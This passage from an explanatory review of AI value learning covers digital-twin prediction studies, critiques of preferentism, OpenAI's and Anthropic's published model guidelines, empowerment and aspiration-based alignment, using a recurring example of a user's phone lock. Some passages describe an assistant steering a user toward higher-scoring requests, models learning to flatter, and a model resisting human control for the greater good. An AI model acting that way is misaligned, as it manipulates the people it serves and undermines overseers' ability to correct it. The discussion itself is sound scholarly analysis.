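Participants' choices did not always match such requests. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 50 random conversations. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the response with the most errors, probably without noticing them. A system that learned from those choices would still move away from accuracy, which participants asked for most often.

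### Simulations of 1,052 interviewed people

The most thorough test on real individuals is in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also completed surveys and played five economic games for real money. They repeated the surveys and games two weeks later, which shows how consistent each person's own responses are. The newest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic.

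The model received varying amounts of information about each person. It then predicted their personality scores, their choices in the games, and their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a large American survey of attitudes. Park and colleagues withheld the answers the model had to predict and removed questions that overlapped with the interview.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly | Correlation with personality scores | Average error in the games, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
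|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common or average answer | 59.3% | None | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

On the survey, predicting from demographic facts was hardly more accurate than guessing the most common answer. With the interview and the other survey answers together, the model closed about two-thirds of the gap between that level and the person's own consistency. A random fifth of the interview was enough to reach 67.1%. The interviews contained the direct answer to about one question in ten, and evidence the model could reason from for about four in ten. For example, it could infer that a full-time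 student probably has no supervisor at work.

Interviews and surveys did not help the model predict people's choices in the games. Simulations that used them reached correlations of only 0.45 to 0.50, and those that used demographic facts did slightly better. People's inconsistency cannot explain the failure, since their choices in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.90. The model's predictions were too close to what someone who cared only about money would do. This is the study's most worrying result for value learning, because only the games required people to give something up to get what they wanted.

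Newer models seem to have improved predictions less than better information about the person has. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) quotes scores that apparently come from an earlier version of the study, in which the researchers divided the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. The scores were 0.74 with demographic facts, 0.83 with the interview and 0.86 with both the interview and the survey. The same calculation for Claude Opus 5.5 gives about 0.76, 0.87 and 0.92, though the questions may not have been identical.

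Data from other people also helped. Park and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the test questions, which raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. Decision trees, an older statistical method, scored 72.6% when trained on other people's answers, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5 scored without those answers. Accurate predictions about Ana may therefore rely partly on patterns shared by people who answer surveys as she does.

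### Digital twins in new situations

In this research, a digital twin is a language model set up to respond as a particular person would. Companies already sell such twins. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

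Accuracy here is one minus the gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. The same model was almost as accurate with less information, scoring 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629.

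The twins did better at telling people apart. Across people, their answers had an average correlation of 0.197 with the real ones, which is weak but higher than the 0.145 for demographic facts and the 0.080 for no information. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Predictions of 3 and 3 are each off by one point, as are predictions of 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

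*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly reports that many models that infer personality from a person's writing had a low average error only because their estimates stayed close to what is typical of the population. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, though a limited one.

Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, and GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall. Park and colleagues got much more encouraging results, but it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the choice of model. Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes on subjects such as politics, religion and family, which people had often touched on in the interviews, whereas Peng and colleagues often asked about situations that the twins' 500 answers did not cover. The failure in the economic games suggests that whether the data covers the subject matters a lot.

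The twins reported less use of Netflix and TikTok than the people they modelled did, and seemed to favour socially desirable answers. Ana's twin might therefore overstate how many evenings she spends writing.

### What a correct prediction leaves open

Ana's inconsistency limits how well any system can predict her answers, but asking her the same question twice can underestimate that limit. Suppose she answers yes to a question 80% of the time, depending on her mood. Two of her answers will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, yet a system that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. A system can therefore match her consistency and still have more to learn, so the 0.92 for Claude Opus 5.5 does not mean that it has learned 92% of what it could learn.

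Ana's answers may change because she misread the question the first time, has no settled view, or has changed her mind. All three appear as inconsistency in a retest, but only a change of mind gives an assistant a reason to act differently.

Even a perfect twin could not determine what Ana wants, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave. It would predict that she says she wants to write and that she scrolls on three evenings out of five, but it could not show which evenings of scrolling are lapses. Asking the twin would not help, because its answers would only be predictions of what Ana would say.

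The twin would be more useful for predicting whether she would object to a plan. An assistant could use it to drop bad ideas early and then ask the real Ana about the rest.

These studies provide little evidence about inner conflict. The most relevant results come from the games, where a detailed account of someone's life and opinions may not help to predict what they do when money is at stake. Their desires could conflict with their principles, but the model could equally be wrong about how people play. The tests of hidden variables couldn't reveal inner conflict because their artificial users had none.

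### Predicting desires after a change

Most of this research does not vary people's circumstances. Few of the participants' lives will have changed much in two weeks, so a high score mainly shows that a model can predict their answers in their current circumstances. It does not show which desires they would keep if those circumstances changed.

Experiments that vary the situation are more informative about contingency. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments, which compared responses under different conditions, with the participants and their simulations. The simulations predicted well which experiments would have larger effects, with a correlation of 0.92, but exaggerated the size of those effects, typically by a factor of 4.9 when they used interviews and surveys and 8.2 when they used demographic facts. Five experiments are too few for a firm conclusion, and they measured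 immediate reactions, which may differ from lasting changes in what people want.

Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic experiment, which was probably in the model's training data, but did not reproduce it in a new one. An assistant that used such a twin to predict how Ana would spend her evenings in a cabin without reception could badly misjudge how much the cabin would change her.

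A profile can also keep someone pursuing a desire they would otherwise have outgrown. Suppose Ana's assistant interviews her in January, when she wants to write a novel, but by June she would rather paint. If 100 old answers favour writing and 20 new ones favour painting, a method that counts all answers equally still gives writing 83% of the weight. The assistant keeps her evenings free for the novel and treats painting as a distraction. If she goes along with this, her behaviour will seem to confirm the profile, much as Charlie's therapy chatbot could entrench the preferences it had learned.

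Giving recent answers more weight would help, but the assistant might then mistake a bad fortnight for a new ambition.

Researchers could test for this by interviewing people before a large change, such as a first child or a move abroad, and comparing the model's predictions with what those people want a year later. Some errors would come from a poor model, but others might be unavoidable if Dai is right that people's future values are not yet settled.

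## Targets that do not require a utility function

If Ana's future values are not yet settled, nobody can predict them, but her assistant still has to decide what to do this week. Some researchers and companies therefore give AI systems aims that do not depend on a utility function for the user. To test these aims, suppose Ana tells her assistant on Monday to lock her phone on Thursday evening so that she can write, then asks for it back at eight that evening.

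### The case against preferentism

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes preferentism as a cluster of four theses and says that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

- People approximately maximise a utility function that represents their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
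- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Describing people as utility maximisers leaves out their reasons. Ana may rank writing above an evening out because the work absorbs her, or because she promised a friend a chapter. A system given only the ranking can't predict what she would want once the friend has the chapter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. Ana first evaluates each evening by separate standards, such as how creative, restful or affectionate it would be. She then weighs these standards against one another as far as she can, which may leave some evenings unranked. Finally, she acts on whatever ranking she has. A utility function could represent a complete ranking, but not how she arrived at it.

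They also suggest interpreting her lapses through resource rationality, the idea that many apparent mistakes are sensible ways of saving time and mental effort. Acting out of habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. A system that assumed this would give more weight to choices people make after longer thought, so it would trust Ana's plan on Monday more than her request on Thursday. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. If so, it works by supplying the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said a system needs. That assumption can be wrong, because people sometimes think for a long time about how to impress others.

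Thornley objects to expected utility theory as a standard of rationality because people can protect themselves from exploitation without complete preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that for many utility functions, finding the best choices would take impractically long, so even a very capable system might do better with rougher methods. The theory also predicts little by itself, because even a machine that does nothing maximises some utility function.

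Maximising one function across every situation can also give a system a reason to steer its user. Suppose that the assistant scores R(s, c) for reaching situation s when Ana has made request c, and that it maximises the total over time:

U = Σ R(sₜ, cₜ).

If an assistant can score 3 on an evening when Ana asks for help with her novel and 9 on an evening when she asks for videos, two evenings of writing and three of videos are worth 33. Five evenings of videos are worth 45, so the assistant scores higher if it gets her to ask for videos. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the assistant rank outcomes only within a given sequence of requests, with no preference between outcomes that follow different sequences. It would then do its best with whatever Ana asked for and gain nothing by changing what she asks for, but it would also have no reason to avoid steering her by accident. How to build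 such a system at scale remains unclear.

They object to serving one person's preferences on largely familiar grounds, namely that preferences change, conflict and depend on other people. They add that designers of systems that serve groups often confuse different kinds of preference. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, yet judge on balance that it shouldn't. Raters who overlook insults to a minority will also train a system to overlook them, so it may be better to ask the people harmed. Using a single AI to plan for everyone would also require an enormous amount of computation, and any developer able to build one would have strong incentives not to make it impartial.

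Preferentists have some good replies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept reward functions for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people can usually say how they would trade price against quality. For harder cases, a preferentist can count only informed preferences, or exclude choices influenced by addiction, as some economists do. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that these adjustments rely on judgements about what counts as full information or a distorted choice, which preferences alone cannot supply. This is a strong objection to the claim that preferences are all a system needs, but the alternatives need similar judgements.

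### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that designers align each AI system with norms suited to its role. They argue that developers already do this to some extent. When raters compare two responses, they usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless rather than which they would enjoy more. The resulting score measures how well a response meets a standard for assistants and isn't anybody's utility function.

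They describe what a good general-purpose assistant would do. It would remember how little it knows about Ana, and would hesitate to assume that what she wanted in one situation applies in another. If she couldn't rank her novel against her partner, it would help her understand the choice without pretending to know which was better. It would recognise that her values can matter more than a momentary request, and would let those values change without manipulating them. It might refuse if she asked it to hurt someone.

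On Thursday, these norms conflict. Respect for Ana's choices favours returning the phone, while the priority of her values may favour keeping it locked. To decide, the assistant has to judge whether writing is one of her values and whether her request is a lapse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences. The norms add guidance on using that knowledge, such as how sure the assistant must be before it refuses a request.

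The people a system affects would negotiate its norms. Zhi-Xuan presented an earlier version of the proposal in which the ideal was whatever a society would agree to after free discussion among equals. AI systems could point out conflicts between laws or suggest new rules, but people would have to approve the changes.

Wei Dai doubted that anyone understands societies well enough to design these roles and norms. Zhi-Xuan had cited Confucian thought as an encouraging example, but Dai considered it a warning. China failed to design new institutions to meet the challenge of the industrial European powers, and after decades of conflict it adopted a form of government that caused enormous suffering. Social science may have improved since then, but AI could change societies faster, and systems whose values and abilities fall outside the human range would make past experience less useful. Dai also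 saw an advantage in analysing AI systems as utility maximisers, because researchers may be able to build on well-understood mathematics, although this is harder than it looks.

Zhi-Xuan told other critics that AI systems would at first mostly help with existing tasks, for which societies already have laws and norms. This answer works fairly well for Ana's assistant, since secretaries, coaches and therapists have long dealt with people who change their minds. It is less convincing for systems that do things no person has done.

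Another reader argued that norms work partly because the people who follow them share human habits and limitations. A system that knew only the wording of the rules could obey them all and still do great harm, and to understand their purpose it would have to learn much of what value learning was meant to provide. The reader seems right about how much the system would need to know, but it would not have to maximise the values it had learned. For example, an assistant can use its understanding of Ana to notice that she is tired on Thursday without trying to arrange the best possible life for her.

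### Following instructions as the user meant them

An assistant that follows instructions does not need a theory of what is good for Ana, because she decides that herself. It only has to work out what she is asking for, though this is still difficult.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, comes closest to this approach. It gives OpenAI's fixed rules the highest authority, followed by instructions that OpenAI can vary between products, instructions from developers who build on its models, and instructions from users. Below these are defaults, which users can override even without mentioning them. For example, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the model should generally mock a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse.

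OpenAI tells its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording. They may consider a user's long-term goals when giving advice, but must not pursue those goals on their own initiative. If a user is having trouble with a peer, for example, the model can suggest what to say but must never contact the peer uninvited. When a request seems to go against the user's interests, the model may politely object, but should then respect the user's decision. For longer tasks, the user and the model agree in advance on what the model may do and spend, and it must keep to those limits even when exceeding them seems best for the user.

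Under these rules, Ana would probably get her phone back, perhaps with a reminder about her novel, because a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal authority. This is right for someone who has reconsidered, but it fails someone who asked for help because she expected to weaken. Even if she had said on Monday to ignore anything she said on Thursday, the rule would still give priority to Thursday's instruction, which would go against the spirit of her plan.

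The approach also relies on assumptions about what people want. When a request is ambiguous, OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have goals like those of an average, reasonable person. Unless the evidence suggests otherwise, the models should also assume that users have a weak preference for self-actualisation, kindness, truth and the flourishing of humanity. Users can override these modest assumptions, but OpenAI chose them and few users will know about them.

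OpenAI's models may not pursue revenue for the company, a rule that addresses Carroll and colleagues' concern about companies that profit from changing their users. The models should therefore not push a paid plan on someone who is short of money and doesn't need it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company updated the Model Spec in August 2026, mainly the guidance on how models should relate to teenagers, handle false premises and describe their own limits.

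### Weighing requests against wellbeing

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and relies more on judgement than on rules. Anthropic tells Claude to consider a user's immediate desires, their deeper goals, the standards they take for granted, their right to make their own decisions, and their long-term wellbeing.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to fix a bug. The user probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices, but it doesn't have to fix them. If the user prefers a fix that Claude thinks is worse, Claude can say so and then do it the user's way. If the user adds that their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might consider whether to address the user's stress as well.

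Anthropic gives no formula for balancing these considerations. On Thursday, Claude could remind Ana of her plan and ask whether she still wants the phone. If she does, her right to run her own life would count strongly in favour of returning it. Anthropic warns Claude against assuming too much about what users "really" want, but also against encouraging people to rely on Claude in ways they would not endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but Ana wants to become a better writer, so she would probably not want Claude to write her chapters.

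That test relies on idealised desires again, since Claude has to predict what Ana would endorse if she thought about it. For guidance on wellbeing, Anthropic refers to humanity's accumulated wisdom, which generally treats flattery and manipulation as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful. A critic writing for Lawfare objects that the document takes a Western view, in which the basic moral unit is an individual who makes autonomous choices. In a culture that puts family first, people might think Ana's partner should have a say in her Thursdays.

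Others worry about giving models goals of this kind at all. In a discussion of *Claude’s new constitution*, one commenter reported that several acquaintances preferred OpenAI's emphasis on following orders because they feared that a model with long-term goals might decide to resist human control for the greater good. Anthropic tries to prevent this by telling Claude to prioritize human oversight over its other values. Whether that priority is right and whether training can reliably produce it are separate questions.

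OpenAI ranks sources of instructions, and Anthropic asks for an overall judgement. Both want the model to ask when a request is truly unclear, and neither tells it to learn a utility function for the user. Developers may still train a model to maximise a score for following such rules, but that score would rate the assistant's responses rather than rank all the lives Ana could lead. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as intended.

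### Keeping a person's options open

An assistant could try to help Ana without working out her goals, by increasing what she is able to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues refer to research by Du and colleagues on this idea, which researchers call empowerment. In the simplest case, where every action has a certain result, a person's empowerment is

log₂(number of different outcomes the person can bring about).

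With her phone unlocked on Thursday, Ana can write, scroll or see her partner, so her empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58. Locking the phone removes scrolling and lowers her empowerment to log₂ 2 = 1. An assistant that maximized her empowerment for that evening alone would return the phone, and would have refused to lock it.

Looking further ahead could reverse the verdict, because a finished novel might bring Ana an agent, readers and the chance to write another. Locking the phone now could then give her more options next year. But the lock can make the novel possible only if she is unable to write with the phone beside her. To measure her empowerment, the assistant therefore has to decide whether her lapses are free choices, which it could not tell from her behaviour.

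Measuring empowerment also requires deciding which outcomes count as different. If each of 1,000 videos on Ana's phone is a separate outcome, unlocking the phone raises her empowerment from 1 to log₂ 1,002 ≈ 9.97. Most people would say this greatly exaggerates her gain. A designer could group the videos together, but only by judging that the differences between them matter little to her. That is still a judgement about what she wants, though a much less demanding one than a complete utility function.

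An assistant that went too far in keeping options open would prevent people from committing to anything. Ana gives up other options when she settles down with a partner or spends five years on one book, and she may value both partly because they are commitments. If Chang is right that people can resolve a hard choice by committing to one option, an assistant that always preserved the alternatives would interfere with that. Giving Ana more control could also leave her partner with less.

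Keeping a person's options open is a more attractive goal when nobody knows what they will want. An assistant that protects Ana's health and savings gives her more to choose from later, whether she becomes a writer or a painter. This goal would be a sensible default for decisions about the distant future, but it is a poor guide to near-term ones.

### Thick values

Edelman and colleagues propose that systems learn people's values in a more structured form, which they call a thick model of value. Philosophers call concepts such as honesty and health thick because they both describe and evaluate, whereas "better" only evaluates. A thick model of value also records what a value is for and how it relates to other values, and it separates values from cravings, fashions and social pressure. Preferences mix all of these together, so someone who puts work before family looks the same in the data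 whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others.

They also criticise describing values in ordinary text, which they see in both constitutional training and OpenAI's Model Spec. Suppose developers tell a model to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps the student pass, refusing may help the student learn, and explaining the ideas does some of each. The instruction alone doesn't settle which kind of help the developers meant. The criticism is fair for short slogans, but less so for long documents that give reasons and examples.

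The best-developed method they describe is Moral Graph Elicitation, by Klingefjord and colleagues:

1. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
2. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some people who began by wanting the chatbot to quote the Bible against abortion came to focus on whether the girl could talk to a trusted, more experienced mentor.
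3. It records these considerations as values, provided that people do not want them merely as a means to something else.
4. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser.
5. Their judgements form a graph, which an algorithm uses to find the values that the group considers wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging on a subject as divisive as abortion, but people can agree that a process is fair even when its result is mistaken.

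In an interview like this, Ana might say that on her best evenings she notices when a sentence comes out right or her partner laughs. If she could name nothing comparable about her phone, the assistant would have a reason to treat scrolling as a habit. If she talked about keeping up with distant friends, the assistant could protect those conversations and block the rest. Her answers would be more useful than a tally of her evenings, and they would help the assistant handle an unfamiliar app.

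However, separating values from other desires itself requires a judgement. A person who enjoys silly videos may only be able to say that they are fun, and an interviewer looking for deeper meaning could wrongly dismiss them. If Byrnes is right, Ana's answers would also depend on what her friends admire. And since she values both writing and her partner, the assistant would still need a way to choose between them on a free evening. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

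The larger proposal is to align institutions as well as AI systems. A user may want meaningful connection, which a platform measures as daily active users and investors see as quarterly revenue, so neither measures what the user wanted. One remedy would be an AI intermediary that negotiates for thousands of consumers and pays companies according to how much they improve those consumers' lives, by the consumers' own values. Ana's phone would be less of a problem if the companies behind her apps earned more when she finished her novel. But those companies would also have a strong incentive to influence how the intermediary measured her life.

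### Desires that a system should not serve

All these targets start from what people want, request or value. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that this is a mistake when people's values are harmful. It cites a UNICEF estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline in a given month, and reports that roughly 30% of adults believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. In surveys in Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents said accepting a bribe is never justifiable. Bribery can be a reasonable way for individuals to cope with bad institutions, but an AI that helped everyone engage in bribery would strengthen those institutions.

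Kazeev and Phan propose that an AI system should pursue competence, meaning that it actually solves the user's problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They would let cultures differ in language and conventions, and on many real trade-offs, such as economic growth against conservation, but would not let approval override the limits. People say they want honest AI, but in the moment they often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on ratings teaches a model to flatter users.

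The limits also protect people from well-meant deception. A false compliment about Ana's last chapter might keep her writing all winter, and a system optimized only for results would learn to give it. Kazeev and Phan would forbid the compliment even if it worked, because they treat honesty as a limit on the system's methods and do not weigh it against the outcome.

They share Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' rejection of preferentism but distrust negotiation as a remedy, since people with harmful values could negotiate harmful norms. A reader of Zhi-Xuan's earlier proposal had raised a similar problem. If a simple majority decides, 60% of people could agree to exploit the other 40%, and if everyone must agree, the group may never reach a decision.

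Critics may say that the proposed limits also reflect one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan reply that each limit can be checked against something other than popular opinion, such as facts, outcomes, what the system represents as true, or how predictably officials apply the law. This reply works well for accuracy, but the limits still allow some things that Kazeev and Phan want to exclude. By their own figures, hitting a child at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate assistant would tell a parent about the harm it does. If the parent still wanted help, refusing would require a judgement about the child's interests that none of the four standards includes.

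Competence also requires a goal, which Kazeev and Phan leave to the user. They would probably favor the goal Ana set on Monday over the one she set on Thursday, because they blame late-night scrolling on products designed to exploit people's momentary choices. But accuracy, honesty and lawfulness don't determine which goal the assistant should pursue.

Subjectivists can accept much of this position. They can agree that an assistant should refuse to help someone take bribes or beat a child, because those acts harm other people. Street made the same point about the coherent Caligula. Subjectivists object only to the further claim that some of Ana's private desires are flaws whatever she thinks of them. If her wish to write matters more than her wish to scroll because she cares about it more deeply, that is a fact about her own attitudes. If she stopped caring about writing, an assistant that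 still steered her toward it would be serving someone else's ideal.

*Positive Alignment* argues that developers have concentrated on preventing harm, which can produce systems that are safe but do people little good. In its view, AI systems should also support human flourishing, but users and communities should decide what flourishing means for them. The paper therefore distinguishes guidance a person has consented to from guidance experts impose. Ana could authorise an assistant to bring her evenings into line with her larger goals, while someone else could choose one that simply follows orders.

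This answers most of the subjectivist's objection, since the aspirations have to be Ana's own. It still gives what she wants for her life some authority over what she wants at the moment, and on Thursday she withdraws the consent she gave on Monday. As a compromise, she could agree on Monday that the assistant will return the phone twenty minutes after she asks for it, whenever that is. A passing urge might fade in that time, and if she had really changed her mind, she would only have a short wait. But somebody has to choose the delay, and Ana would probably choose a longer one on Monday than on Thursday.
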